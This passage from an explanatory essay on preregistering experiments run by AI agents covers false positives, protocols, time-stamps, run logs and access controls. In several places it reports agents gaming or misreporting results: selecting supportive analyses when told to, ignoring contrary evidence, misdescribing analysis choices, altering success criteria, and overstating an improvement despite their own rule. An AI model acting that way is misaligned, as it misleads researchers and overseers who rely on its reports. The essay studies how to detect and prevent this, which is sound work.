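| Asher and colleagues | Analyse data with null or near-null results, under varying pressure | Choosing the analysis | Stable estimates and refusals under direct requests; systematic search under another framing |
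| Alizadeh and colleagues | Test one hypothesis, with or without an instruction to favour it | Turning many estimates into a verdict | Supportive verdicts rose from 10% to 90% for Claude Code and from 15% to 25% for Codex |
| Gunsilius and colleagues | Find something compelling in data with no effects | Choosing both the question and the analysis | Significant findings 54% to 98% of the time |

Gunsilius and colleagues probably found so many false positives partly because they asked agents only for a compelling finding, so a significant result about anything could count. An agent testing whether immigration reduces support for social policy has less freedom, because it can't count a significant result about something else as evidence for that claim.

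The instructions also differed, and small differences seem to matter. The coding agents mostly reported null results when asked neutral questions about real data. They refused when Asher and colleagues openly asked for significant results, but Claude Code largely complied when Alizadeh and colleagues told it to select supportive results.

No company's agents were consistently better. Claude Code was much easier to steer than Codex on the immigration question, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported fewer false findings than GPT-6.1-Sol in the simulated data. Newer models still report too many false findings, and even the lowest rate of false findings that Gunsilius and colleagues found was more than ten times the intended 5%. Results for particular models may soon be out of date, and some of Luo and colleagues' experiments used o3-mini, a model from early 2025.

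Whether a team finds selection can also depend on the stage it examines. Alizadeh and colleagues compared all the estimates an agent produced and found little change, while Gunsilius and colleagues looked at the one analysis an agent chose to report. An agent could run the same 50 analyses every time and still choose which one to report based on the results. The reported finding would then be biased even though the full set of estimates looked unbiased.

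AI agents can reach different results without searching for favourable ones. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, had 150 Claude Code agents independently test six hypotheses about trading in a large stock-market fund. The agents had the same data but often chose different measures, so their results differed. If a researcher publishes only the most favourable of the 150 results, the researcher has made the selection, and the log of that run may show nothing wrong.

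Selection built into a system and selection that a user asks for need different remedies. Developers can keep test scores out of a reward function without knowing what the user intends. They can't simply prohibit agents from trying many analyses, because exploratory work requires trying many. An open-ended request for something interesting may fit neither case, since the user has not asked for bias and the developer may not have built it in. Gunsilius and colleagues note that a user could avoid this source of selection by specifying the whole analysis in the first request, but would then lose much of the flexibility that makes coding agents useful.

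## What should the plan for an automated experiment contain?

Fixing an analysis in advance requires knowing which choices the experiment involves. Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template that lists many of these choices for studies in which AI agents are the subjects. In such a study, a researcher might give a language model an economic game that psychologists usually give to people, and record how it plays. A person still designs the study and analyses the results. When an agent does this work, the plan also has to limit what the agent may do.

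Most of the template also applies to automated experiments. The agent is a language model with its own version, prompt and settings, and its experiments often test other models.

| Field | What Vaccaro's template fixes | What to add when an agent runs the study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, such as "gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4" | The versions of the agent and of any model that scores answers |
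| Prompts | The full text, word for word | The agent's own instructions |
| Sampling settings | Temperature (how random the output is), random seeds, limits on length and time | The same limits for every method in the comparison |
| Retries and exclusions | What happens to refused, unreadable or missing answers | What happens when a whole run crashes |
| Outcome and test | The primary outcome and the statistical test | The program that calculates both |
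| Decision rule | The result that will count as support | Who or what applies the rule |

The plan should include the agent's instructions because they can determine the verdict, as they did for Claude Code on the immigration question. For a model that anyone can download, the template also requires a hash, a short code that changes if the model file changes.

The plan should include rules for retries, because retries can create a difference between methods that perform equally well. Suppose a model gives an unreadable answer 10% of the time and is right in 80% of the rest, so it scores 72% if unreadable answers count as wrong. If the agent retries each unreadable answer once, the score rises to about 79%. An agent that did this only for the new method would give it a seven-point lead over a method that performs identically. Thomas and colleagues suggest a rule such as one rerun with identical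 settings, after which the researcher drops any answer that is still unreadable or fills it in by a stated method. They also want a limit on unreadable answers, above which the researcher abandons the model.

The decision rule should leave nothing to interpret. *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), for example, counted a hypothesis as supported only if a specified test gave a p-value below 0.05 and the difference went in the predicted direction. Every other outcome was "not supported", and the researchers promised to report a null result as prominently as a positive one.

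A program should apply the rule where possible, because agents often fail to respond to contrary evidence. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of more than 25,000 agent runs. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26% of cases.

### 2,430 versions of one experiment

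Vaccaro's anchoring simulation shows how much results can vary when a plan doesn't specify these fields. In the simulation, a model sees a number (the anchor) before it makes an estimate. The 2,430 versions combine nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama), three system prompts, three distances for the anchor, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers.

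For each version, she calculated an anchoring index. An index of zero means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 0.5 means that raising the anchor by 100 would typically raise the estimate by 50. People usually score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

Some of this spread is probably real, since models can differ and some questions may produce more anchoring than others. Only the rule for outliers is purely a choice about analysis. Vaccaro calls the simulation illustrative and takes no position on whether language models are prone to anchoring.

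A researcher who bases a general claim on a few of these results could have picked the ones that support it, since there are 84 ways to choose three models out of nine. Vaccaro's template therefore requires anyone who tests robustness to list every model, prompt and setting beforehand and to report all of them. The researcher can also register a rule for combining the results, such as taking the average or the worst case. An agent can run the whole list with little effort, which makes the requirement easier to meet.

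### What to add when an agent runs the study

Vaccaro's article covers experiments on models that are already trained. An agent that trains models has more choices to make, and it can repeat a training run until one gives a favorable result.

The plan should therefore cap the number of runs and the computing time, and require a log entry for every run. ClawHub's *Research Harness v1.3*, a set of instructions for research agents, for example, requires the agent to register each run, including failures. A reader can then compare the log with the cap.

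The plan should list the random seeds as well as say how many there are. If it says only "ten seeds", the agent could run thirty and report the best ten, whose average would be about one standard deviation too high. Specifying "seeds 1 to 10" rules this out. The plan should also say which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) will be used. This can be the last checkpoint or the one that does best on a separate validation set, but the agent must not choose by test score.

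The plan should allow the baseline, the existing method that the new one has to beat, as many tuning attempts as the new method. If the agent tries 20 configurations of the new method and one of the baseline, the new method will probably look better by luck even when the two are equally good. Rerunning the best configuration with fresh seeds would remove this luck, but tuning usually brings real improvements too, and the new method would keep that advantage.

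The plan should also include a stopping rule. Without one, an agent can keep adding runs until the result looks good, or keep repairing a failed run that a person would have abandoned. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening*, one part of the experiment failed repeatedly. Before the fifth attempt, the researchers wrote down that they would record that part as missing data if it failed again. It failed, and they did so. They wrote the rule late, but before they knew the result of the last attempt.

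Finally, the plan should list the decisions that the agent may make alone. ClawHub's rules let the agent run the study but bar it from changing the research question. A more precise test is whether a decision could affect the comparison. The agent can choose the order of the runs, since that normally can't affect the comparison, but a person should approve excluding a question from the test set because that can.

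Authors will still overlook some choices. *Study design and research governance*, guidance from the publisher Frontiers, suggests asking a language model to list every point in a draft plan where a different decision could change the result, and to give a rule for each. The guidance warns that the model may miss real problems and raise false ones. It recommends repeating the request two or three times and paying most attention to the points that recur.

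### Plans that branch

The plan should allow for unexpected problems. Agents run into broken files, tests that are too easy and models that refuse to answer, often when nobody is watching. If the plan doesn't cover a problem, the agent has to wait for a person or improvise.

Vaccaro's template deals with this through staged plans, which use if-then rules, like the psychologist's in the nap study, to determine later steps of the design. In her example, the researcher begins with a pilot. If the model gets fewer than 20% of the answers right, the researcher adds 500 tokens of context (a token is a short piece of text). If it gets more than 90% right, the researcher takes harder questions from a backup set.

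Such rules suit agents particularly well. A program can check the conditions, and writing out 30 branches takes an agent almost no time. The agent can then adapt overnight without making any new decision about the design.

A branch can also end the study. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), a set of preregistered studies of a language model, the researchers agreed beforehand that the result would be "premise not met" if no pair of models met the conditions for the main comparison. An agent with that option has less reason to force an answer from an unsuitable experiment.

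A rule written in advance can still raise the false-positive rate. Suppose the plan has the agent double the sample and test again at 0.05 if the first p-value falls between 0.05 and 0.10. When there is no effect, this raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 5.8%. Vaccaro's pilot rules avoid the problem if the final test uses fresh data, because they depend on how hard the questions are and not on whether the results support the hypothesis. A rule that depends on the main comparison needs a stricter significance threshold, as early looks at the data do.

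### A worked protocol

Suppose a company wants to know whether adding examples in which the right reply is "I don't know" to a language model's training makes it state fewer falsehoods. A person, the study lead, will approve the plan, and an agent will run the experiment. Another language model, the judge, will mark the answers. The protocol could read as follows, with the full prompts and file hashes in an appendix.

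| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Replacing 2,000 of the 20,000 ordinary training examples with "I don't know" examples will lower the rate of false statements by at least 2 percentage points. |
| Models | One downloadable model with 8 billion parameters; exact versions of the agent, the judge and a backup judge. |
| Questions | 1,000 development questions that the agent can see; 2,000 test questions that it cannot. |
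| Settings | Temperature 0; at most 300 tokens per answer; identical prompts for both methods. |
| Tuning | The same six learning rates for each method, one run each with seed 100. Keep the rate that gives the most correct answers to the development questions. |
| Final runs | Seeds 1 to 10 for each method. Use the last checkpoint. |
| Primary outcome | Share of test questions whose answer contains a false statement, according to the judge. |
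| Safeguard | Share of test questions that the model answers correctly. |
| Unreadable judgements | Rerun once with identical settings. If the judgement is still unreadable, drop the question for both models with that seed. |
| Test | Two-sided paired t-test on the differences between models with the same seed. |
| Decision rule | "Supported" if false statements fall by at least 2 points on average, p is below 0.05, and correct answers fall by no more than 2 points. Otherwise "not supported". |
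| Branch | Before the final runs, two people agree on labels for 200 development answers. Use the judge if it matches at least 90% of them. If it does not, try the backup judge. If both fail, stop and report "premise not met". |
| Crashes | After a system error, restart once from the beginning with the same seed. If the run fails again, drop both models with that seed. With fewer than eight pairs left, report "inconclusive". |
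| Limits | 32 planned runs and at most four restarts; 360 hours of computing time. If the limit comes first, report "inconclusive". |
| Stopping | Release the test scores only when the final runs have ended. Add no runs after that. |
| Agent decides alone | Order of runs, choice of machine, and code repairs that leave data, training settings, scoring and analysis unchanged. |
| Study lead decides | Everything else, with a reason, a date and a signature. |
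| Report | Every run and crash. Label any breakdown by topic as exploratory. |

The safeguard is there because a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no false statements. Choosing the learning rate based on correct answers also keeps the agent from tuning directly on the outcome it is supposed to improve.

The number of seeds depends on how much the results vary. If the differences between paired models have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the true reduction is 3 points, the average of ten pairs will reach the 2-point minimum about 98% of the time. If the true reduction is exactly 2 points, the average will fall short half the time. A verdict of "not supported" would therefore not mean the training change does nothing, so the report should give the estimated reduction and its margin of error too.

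This plan still has gaps. For instance, it doesn't define "false statement", so whether an outdated fact counts as one depends on the judge's prompt. The appendix must therefore contain the prompt word for word.

### Two entries in the change record

After the tuning runs are complete, the study lead finds a problem with the test questions. A few days later, one of the final runs crashes. In the OECD's terms for laboratories, the record entry for the problem is an amendment and the entry for the crash is a deviation.

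| | Amendment 1 | Deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 9 March, before the final runs | 12 March, during the final runs |
| What happened | A text search found that 40 test questions also appear in the training examples. | The "I don't know" run with seed 7 stopped when a graphics card failed. The restart failed in the same way. |
| Action | Remove the 40 questions, leaving 1,960. | Drop both models with seed 7, leaving nine pairs. |
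| Results already seen | Scores on the development questions; no test scores | No test scores |
| Sign-off | Study lead approved the change on 9 March. | Study lead acknowledged the failure on 12 March. |

After the amendment, the company can still present the main result as confirmatory. Nobody had seen a test score, and the search looked for matching text, so the lead could not have removed questions because of how the models answered them. The report should state that the claim now covers 1,960 questions instead of 2,000.

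If the same amendment were made after the test scores came out, someone could choose how similar two questions must be to count as duplicates based on which definition gave the better result. The company should then base its verdict on all 2,000 questions, as planned, and report the smaller set as an exploratory check. If the overlap is bad enough to make the planned result meaningless, it should withdraw the confirmatory claim and run a new test.

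The main claim also remains confirmatory after the crash, but the company has to show that the missing pair could not easily have changed the verdict. Suppose that in the other nine pairs, false statements fell by an average of 2.9 points, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and correct answers stayed the same. The verdict would have been "not supported" only if false statements had risen by more than 5 points in the missing pair, which is very unlikely given how little the other pairs varied.

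A crash is harmless only if it has nothing to do with the method. If four runs failed and all four used the "I don't know" examples, the new data might be causing the failures, and the runs that finished would no longer be a fair sample. An agent could also stop a run because its training looked poor and report it as a crash. The protocol allows restarts only after a system error, so the record should include the error message.

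### Is a plan worthwhile when a run costs a dollar?

Preregistration may seem excessive for an experiment that anyone can repeat in a minute. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton (2023) used GPT-3 in place of people in four economics experiments, which together cost about $50. Vaccaro quotes an argument from Horton and his co-authors that preregistration works for ordinary studies because their high costs already discourage researchers from trying many versions. When an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, they write, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be."

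They do not deny that researchers can try prompts until one gives the answer they want. A later version of the paper, written with Apostolos Filippas and Benjamin Manning, also recommends reporting the results under many variations of the prompt and publishing all the code. Horton and his co-authors varied the prompt in an experiment about whether a shop may fairly raise the price of snow shovels after a storm, changing the context and translating the prompt into other languages and back. In all four versions, simulated people with more right-wing views generally found the increase fairer. They could not reverse this pattern, although simulated liberals were slightly more tolerant than moderates in the translated version.

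Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make a plan more necessary, and she thinks preregistration can supply the friction that high costs used to provide. She draws a comparison with meta-analysis, which combines the results of published studies. Reanalysing those studies costs almost nothing, yet registering the plan is now widely accepted as good practice. She argues that public code does not remove the need for a plan either, because readers can repeat the version the researcher chose but cannot see the versions the researcher tried and dropped.

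Horton and his co-authors have a good case for very cheap experiments. A sceptic with $50 could rerun a one-dollar experiment with fifty new wordings, and would learn more about whether the finding is fragile than from a registered plan. Vaccaro's word "friction" is also too strong, since a plan takes little effort to write and cannot by itself rule out concealed earlier runs.

Their remedy works less well for the experiments that agents increasingly run. To check the protocol above, a reader would have to train 20 models, and more to repeat the tuning, which few reviewers would do. Someone also has to choose which variations to report, and an agent under pressure could choose the favorable ones. Vaccaro suggests registering the whole set of variations in advance, which combines the two approaches, and there is little reason not to do this for experiments that cost a dollar.

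### A public registry for hypotheses from AI

Bisht and colleagues want AI systems to register their hypotheses in one public, machine-readable database before starting any simulation or automated laboratory test. The agent's software could do this with a single automatic request. Human researchers often skip preregistration because it takes extra work, but someone would have to deliberately bypass an automatic step.

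The database would also preserve failures, which journals seldom publish. Bisht and colleagues suggest using it to train later systems to recognise dead ends and propose more varied ideas.

They have some evidence that models' ideas lack variety. They gave 12 leading models papers on materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses. In materials science, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. If agents at many companies keep testing the same few ideas, they will be like the twenty teams that honestly tested the same useless treatment. A shared database would let readers see every attempt.

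Registering a hypothesis is not enough, however, so the database would need the fields of a full protocol. In economics, registration without an analysis plan made no detectable difference to selective reporting. An agent that had registered "this training change reduces false statements" could still choose among judges, seeds and checkpoints.

The number of hypotheses an agent can test is another difficulty. An agent that registered and tested 1,000 false hypotheses at the 5% threshold would get about 50 significant results, each properly registered beforehand. Readers would be protected only if the database made the other 950 easy to see. Bisht and colleagues accept that it would be hard to get researchers to agree on a central database and use it.

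### Tools that require a prediction first

Several developers offer tools that instruct an agent to write a prediction before it runs an experiment. Most are "skills", folders of written instructions that the agent loads when they seem relevant to a task. The descriptions below come from the developers themselves.

K-Dense's *Introducing Science Superpowers* presents a free set of fifteen skills for AI agents. The agent may not load a dataset until the user has approved a precise question that the data could answer either way. It then writes down its hypotheses, exact analysis, prediction and decision rule, including the result that would prove it wrong, and saves this plan in git, which records successive versions of files. Anything it does outside the plan counts as exploratory. K-Dense calls these steps mandatory, but its announcement gives no test results showing that agents follow them.

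A skill listed on skills.sh makes the agent save a new protocol before every experiment in a long series that states the change, the prediction and the reason. In *experiment runner*, the prediction must include a minimum effect, and the agent must refuse to record an experiment if the code has unsaved changes. A program on PyPI, the main library of Python software, stores the plan's hash and time with a statement of what had already been run, such as "nothing run".

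The skill *hypothesis first* has a second agent check that the plan is complete and specific before the first agent saves it. Any change after that counts as a violation. This is stricter than good laboratory practice, which allows a documented amendment with a reason. In the worked example, the company would have to keep the 40 duplicated questions or start again with a new plan. Starting again takes little work before the final runs. Later on, people have a reason to hide corrections, because an honest correction counts as a violation just as a concealed one does.

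A written instruction works only if the agent obeys it, and the agents in the previous section did not always keep to their plans. Some researchers therefore built the rule into the software that runs the experiment. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening*, the command that starts a run fails if the protocol differs by even one character from the saved version. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, the analysis stops if anyone has altered a script that the researchers had fixed in advance, though the researchers could still amend the list of scripts and record the change.

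Such a block needs testing. For *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026), researchers saved plans with baselines, a predicted range for the effect, and criteria for success and for giving up. Two pilot experiments then produced verdicts within about 15 minutes. The researchers had also written a program to block publication of any experiment without an earlier plan, but they later found that it had never been connected to the rest of the system and saw no evidence that it had ever worked. Anyone relying on a block like this can test it in a minute by changing one word of the plan and trying to start a run.

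## How can anyone tell that the plan came before the results?

A plan came before the results if the plan existed by a certain time and the results did not exist yet. A time-stamp supports only the first of these claims. A program that blocks a run when someone has altered the plan can show that the plan stayed the same, but not that nobody had already run the experiment.

In studies of people, the second claim is usually easy to believe. If the psychologist registers her nap study on 1 March and reports on 120 students in June, she could have cheated only by testing 120 students before March. She would have had to recruit them, book rooms and rely on none of them mentioning it. If each attempt takes six months, she can make two in a year of secret work. If naps do nothing, two attempts give her about a 10% chance of at least one false positive.

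A computational experiment can take a single evening. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), a study of how AI agents use outdated information in their memory, time-stamped the plans for two extra experiments at 21:13 UTC on 26 August 2026 and had locked the data from all 3,000 language model calls by 23:22. Nothing suggests that the author had already run the experiments, but there would have been time to do so that afternoon. At two hours per attempt, a researcher could make 84 attempts in a week and, with no real effect, would have an almost 99% chance of at least one false positive.

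Experiments that need a lot of computation are harder to run secretly before the plan is published. *LoopTitan* (2026), a project that compares designs for language models, published the plan for one study at 10:28 UTC on 3 November 2026 and had launched its eight training runs by 13:42. Those runs took 315 hours of graphics-processor time. Running them secretly beforehand would have taken about another 315 hours, and whoever manages the processors would probably have noticed.

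### What a hash and a time-stamp establish

The company testing "I don't know" examples could prove that its protocol existed on 1 March without showing it to anyone yet.

1. The study lead runs the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single character of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.
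2. She sends only the hash to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that never sees the protocol.
3. The authority adds the current time, signs the hash and the time together with its secret key, and returns the signed record.
4. When the study is over, she publishes the protocol and the record. A reader hashes the protocol, checks that the result matches the hash in the record, and checks that the signature really is the authority's.

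The hash shows that the published protocol is identical to the file the lead hashed, but the date comes from the signed record. *RFC 3161* (Adams et al., 2001), the internet standard for these records, calls this a "proof-of-existence", meaning evidence that the data existed before a particular time. The record doesn't show whether anyone followed the protocol, how many other protocols the company time-stamped that day, or whether the results were already on someone's computer.

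The timestamping service itself might lie about the time. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) wanted to make back-dating infeasible even if the service colludes. One of their solutions links the records in a chain, so each record depends on the hash of the one before. To insert a plan dated last month, the service would have to change every record since. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), a company called Surety has used the idea since 1995. The chain's current hash has appeared in the *New York Times*, so a forger would also have to alter the printed copies.

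Many research teams rely instead on the version-control program git. It dates every saved version by the clock on the user's own computer, but the user can change that clock or rewrite the history. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) dated its plan this way and acknowledges that this is weaker than registering it with a third party. Sending the hash to an outside service as well would have taken a few minutes.

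None of this shows when the results were produced. A researcher can show that they came after the plan only if they depend on something that did not exist when the plan was filed. For example, the plan could say that the random seeds will come from a public lottery draw the following week. Nobody could have produced results with those seeds before the draw, except by guessing the numbers. This prevents the researcher from choosing lucky seeds, but not from choosing a prompt that gives the wanted answer with almost any seed.

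### Exploring first and registering the winner

Suppose a researcher tries fifteen prompts, finds one that gives the result she wants, registers it as if it were her first idea, and runs it again. Her plan came before the registered run, but how much that run protects a reader depends on what has changed since she first tried the prompt. With the same model, the same questions and a temperature of 0, it will mostly repeat the earlier result. With new questions, a result that was pure luck will be significant again only 5% of the time, but a prompt that pushes the model towards the wanted answer will probably still do so.

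Vaccaro's template requires researchers to state how many prompts they explored during piloting, which models they tried, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Piloting is often a legitimate part of designing an experiment, so Vaccaro does not regard trying fifteen prompts as misconduct. But readers need to know how many prompts were tried, because the researcher may have chosen the registered one for the result it gave. Researchers must also confirm that they have not started collecting data.

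All of this depends on honesty. Vaccaro accepts that the confirmation does not guarantee compliance, because dishonest researchers can lie. But she argues that a lie on the record is riskier than silence, especially where researchers also have to share their raw outputs. That is a fair argument about people with reputations to protect, but an AI agent's pilot history should come from logs, because agents have misdescribed how they chose their analyses. The model's provider may also have records of how heavily an account used the model before the registration date, although these would miss any use through a second account.

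Disclosure works better when researchers keep both the original plan and the amended one. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) tested a system in which an AI agent picks its own research question and writes the paper. Fujimura preregistered five runs and excluded a pilot whose result was already known. After seeing the results of three runs, Fujimura amended the plan to count the pilot as one of the five and cancelled the last run. The paper reports this as a deviation. A reader who objects can ignore the pilot and judge the system on the other four runs.

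### Registering many plans and reporting one

A researcher can also cheat without running an experiment before time-stamping its plan, as the psychologist could with her five private plans for nap studies. If she time-stamps and follows 200 plans for testing effects that do not exist, about ten tests will be significant at the 5% level. She can then publish one of these with its plan and genuine time-stamp, and never mention the other 199.

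Time-stamping services make this easier, because hashing a plan takes almost no effort and reveals nothing about it. Haber and Stornetta offered complete privacy as an advantage of their method, and it is one for an inventor protecting an idea. In preregistration, it means that nobody can tell how many undisclosed plans a researcher has time-stamped.

Registries have partial defences. Thomas and colleagues point out that AsPredicted flags and blocks nearly identical plans. This would catch someone who registered 200 slight variations of one hypothesis, but not someone who registered 200 different hypotheses. OSF's embargoes end, but after four years few people will be checking a paper about a language model.

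The remedy is a complete list of the plans with their outcomes. A reader who sees that 10 of 200 tests succeeded can tell that chance alone would produce about that many. If 40 had succeeded, some of the effects would almost certainly be real, though the list wouldn't show which. Under the Bonferroni correction, each of the 200 tests would need a p-value of 0.00025 or less to count as a success.

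An incomplete list of tests can mislead more than no list, because it makes the correction for multiple tests look rigorous. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), a study of methods for evaluating language models, did not register its plan with a third party. It relies instead on having reported every hypothesis tested, and it corrects for the ten tests it documents. That correction is sound if only ten tests were run. If a team ran 50 independent tests and documented ten, the corrected threshold of 0.005 would give a 22% chance of at least one false positive.

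Whoever benefits from a short list of runs should not be the one keeping it. A laboratory's master schedule covers only that laboratory. Bisht and colleagues would have one public registry keep the list for all AI systems, which would work only if every system used it. A more reliable keeper is whoever controls something every run needs, such as the data or the computing time.

*STAR* (2019) describes a system in which researchers receive a dataset only in encrypted form, and a group of independent parties jointly computes each statistical test without decrypting the data. Every test has to go through this group, so an auditor can later see all the tests a researcher ran, and the group can certify that a result took the other tests into account. *STAR* implements four common tests and reports that the system adds little computation for researchers. The method works only if no unencrypted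 copy of the data exists. It would not restrain an agent that can generate new data by querying a language model.

For agents, the system that allocates computing time is usually the better place to keep the list of runs. LoopTitan's software creates a record of each run before it joins the queue for processors. Over 36 days the project recorded 482 runs from 12 studies, including 31 that failed or were stopped, and the researchers published all the records. An outsider can therefore count the attempts behind each result, as long as nobody ran anything on another machine.

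### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose a protocol that makes it impossible, not just forbidden, to run the real analysis before registering the plan. It applies to studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to read thousands of food diaries and judge whether people ate less. The researcher can adjust her prompts on existing models as much as she likes. She then registers the full procedure, including a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the real analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. That model did not exist when she registered the procedure, so she could not have seen its results.

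The protocol helps only if a prompt that gives a false result on one model often doesn't give it on the next. To test this, Thomas and colleagues took two tasks with known answers and tried to get wrong answers. They ran 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI under 11 configurations, which differed in wording, format and sampling settings. One configuration told the model that polished or generic writing might be a sign of AI. Another gave it ten items at a time instead of one.

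| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| What the model judged | Whether a person or an AI wrote each of 100 reviews | Which of two consecutive days was lower in calories, for 100 pairs of days |
| True answer | None by AI, because the reviews date from 2020 | The second day about half the time, because nobody had tried to change the diets |
| What counted as a false result | At least 3% labelled as AI | Second day judged lower at least 53% of the time |
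| False results with a later model to check | 23 | 44 |
| Failed to carry over to the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 54% to 88% | 58% to 84% |

Fourteen of the models were already out when Thomas and colleagues preregistered their own study on 25 March 2026. The first eligible model after that was xAI's Grok 4.20, released six days later. Seven configurations had given false results on the previous model, GPT 5.4, but only one of them, a food-diary configuration with very random sampling, did so on Grok.

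A determined cheat would register a configuration that seemed likely to give the false result again. Thomas and colleagues tried registering the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model, and the one that had worked on the most models so far. At least 60% of the false results still failed to carry over. Because models from the same company may resemble each other, they also considered each company's models separately. The figure was then at least 50%, though from very few cases.

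They also checked whether the protocol would suppress real findings. They resampled the diary pairs so that the second day was lower in 55% to 95% of them. The next model detected these effects about as often as the original model did on a second measurement.

Using the newest model does not remove the need for registration. Four of the six models released after 25 March still gave a false result under at least one configuration. In the diary task, Grok 4.20 gave two false results under configurations that had performed well on GPT 5.4. A researcher who waited for the new model without registering a plan could have tried different configurations on it and found those results.

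### How much protection the wait gives

In the full results for the diary task, 24% of all valid combinations of model and configuration gave a false result. Among configurations that had just given one on the previous model, the figure was 27%, so searching on the previous model would have given a cheat almost no advantage. In the review task, the figures were 12% and 26%. Some configurations there gave false results on the next model too, so a cheat who picked one would still have gained something.

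A failure rate of about one in four is much higher than the usual 5%, partly because Thomas and colleagues used a lenient fixed threshold instead of a p-value. They had little choice in the review task, because if no review can be by an AI, a single wrong label would be conclusive under an ordinary test. In the diary task, random guessing would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. A conventional one-sided test would require 59, and only two of the diary results were that high. Many of the "false results" that failed to carry over were therefore probably noise, and would often have vanished if the same model had been measured again. The experiment is better evidence that the protocol removes the benefit of searching than that it stops strong, systematic manipulation.

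The samples are also small, with 100 items per task. The confidence intervals treat every combination as independent, although all of them share the same items. Each task asks for one of two labels, so the protocol might work differently for models that write long answers or estimate quantities.

The wait for the next model is short. A researcher who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited 14.5 days on average, with a median of 10.3 days, and an agent could do other work in the meantime. Thomas and colleagues recommend building the protocol into autonomous research systems, so that any analysis using a language model is fixed before the model that will run it is available.

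A loose eligibility rule would let the researcher reject models until a convenient one arrived. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming the model families and setting limits on price and benchmark scores, so that an outsider could decide whether any new model qualifies. A release date is also weaker evidence that the plan came first when the researchers work for the company that makes the model or test it early, because they can try their prompts on it before the public release.

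Many experiments by agents can't use this protocol. When Claude Code analysed survey data on immigration and social policy, the data already existed, and a newer agent could have searched the same data again. A study of one particular model can't switch to its successor either. The company with the "I don't know" examples could choose its judge this way, but it would still have to show that it had not trained its own models in advance.

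### Who should hold the plan, the logs and the scoring code

A hash shows that a plan is unchanged only if whoever might change the plan can't also replace the hash. An agent that keeps both in its own folder can rewrite the plan and compute a new hash to match. If it can edit the scoring code, it can change what counts as a good result instead of searching for one.

Some systems rely on the agent to keep the record. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), the agent logs its reasons, the exact change and the computing budget before each experiment, then adds the result afterwards. This log gives a reader far more information than a finished paper would, but its accuracy depends on the agent.

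Agents can get such records wrong by accident. In three of Fujimura's five runs, the software shortened the agent's conversation to save space, and the agent then mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. Fujimura used the times recorded by a separate management agent instead. The error made no difference to the results, but nobody could have corrected it without the second set of records.

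Separate records also let a reviewer hold an agent to its own rules. In Fujimura's last run, the agent tested whether satellite data helped match wetlands with similar water patterns. Its draft reported an improvement, but a reviewer, a model from a different company working on a copy of the records, found that scrambled satellite data had produced changes just as large. The agent had written a rule for this situation before it saw the results but had not applied it in the summary. After the review, it rewrote the paper to say that it had not established any improvement.

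Access controls can prevent some changes instead of only revealing them. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, warns that an agent may add experiments nobody asked for, alter the criteria for success, or declare success on incomplete results. In that system, every computing task is labeled with the plan item it belongs to, and each agent can reach only its own resources. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026) reports a set of studies of neural networks that model fluids. In the first study, only a rule kept the test data closed. In the next two, the software would not open the data unless the registered plan was in place and unmodified. The researchers still controlled that software, and an agent with the same control could delete the check.

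LoopTitan separates these powers more fully. Agents write code and run experiments, but they can't approve changes to the evaluation code, the data, the configurations or the rules. A program checks each run against the plan using the settings the run recorded, and ignores what the agent reports. One weakness is that the program only reports problems, so an agent has to stop the faulty runs.

Protecting the original plan from later edits is also useful when researchers have good reasons to depart from it. *LoopTitan* registered one estimate of how much results vary by chance, but later found that the variation differed between its two training methods and switched to a separate estimate for each. The switch changed 3 of the 18 verdicts in its main list of comparisons. The paper prints the registered verdict beside each new one, so readers can see which conclusions depend on a decision made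 after the results were in.

For the company in the worked protocol, the division could look like this.

| Item | Who holds it | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol and amendments | The study lead, with a hash at an outside registry or time-stamping authority | Read them and propose changes |
| Run log | The system that allocates computing time, which writes an entry before each run starts | Add comments, but not edit or delete entries |
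| Test questions and scoring code | A separate account that the agent can't open | Submit finished models and receive scores after the final run |
| Model files | Shared storage, with a hash of each file recorded before scoring | Create new files, but not replace old ones |

A researcher who works alone has no colleague to hold these records, but she can deposit the plan in a public registry and run the agent under an account that can't change the logs. These steps protect the integrity of the records but don't ensure that the research is good. *XScientist* (Luo, 2026), a system that gives every hypothesis, attempt and failure its own hash, does not count a passed integrity check as evidence that a claim is true.

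The company's own staff could still tamper with records that the agent can't change. To make tampering detectable, the company can send a hash of the whole run log to an outside time-stamping authority every evening. If someone later deletes thirty failed runs from the log for 12 March, the log will no longer match that evening's hash. The hash can't reveal a run that was never logged, so the company also has to ensure that nobody can get computing time without creating a log entry.

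## When is a person's approval of an agent's plan more than nominal?

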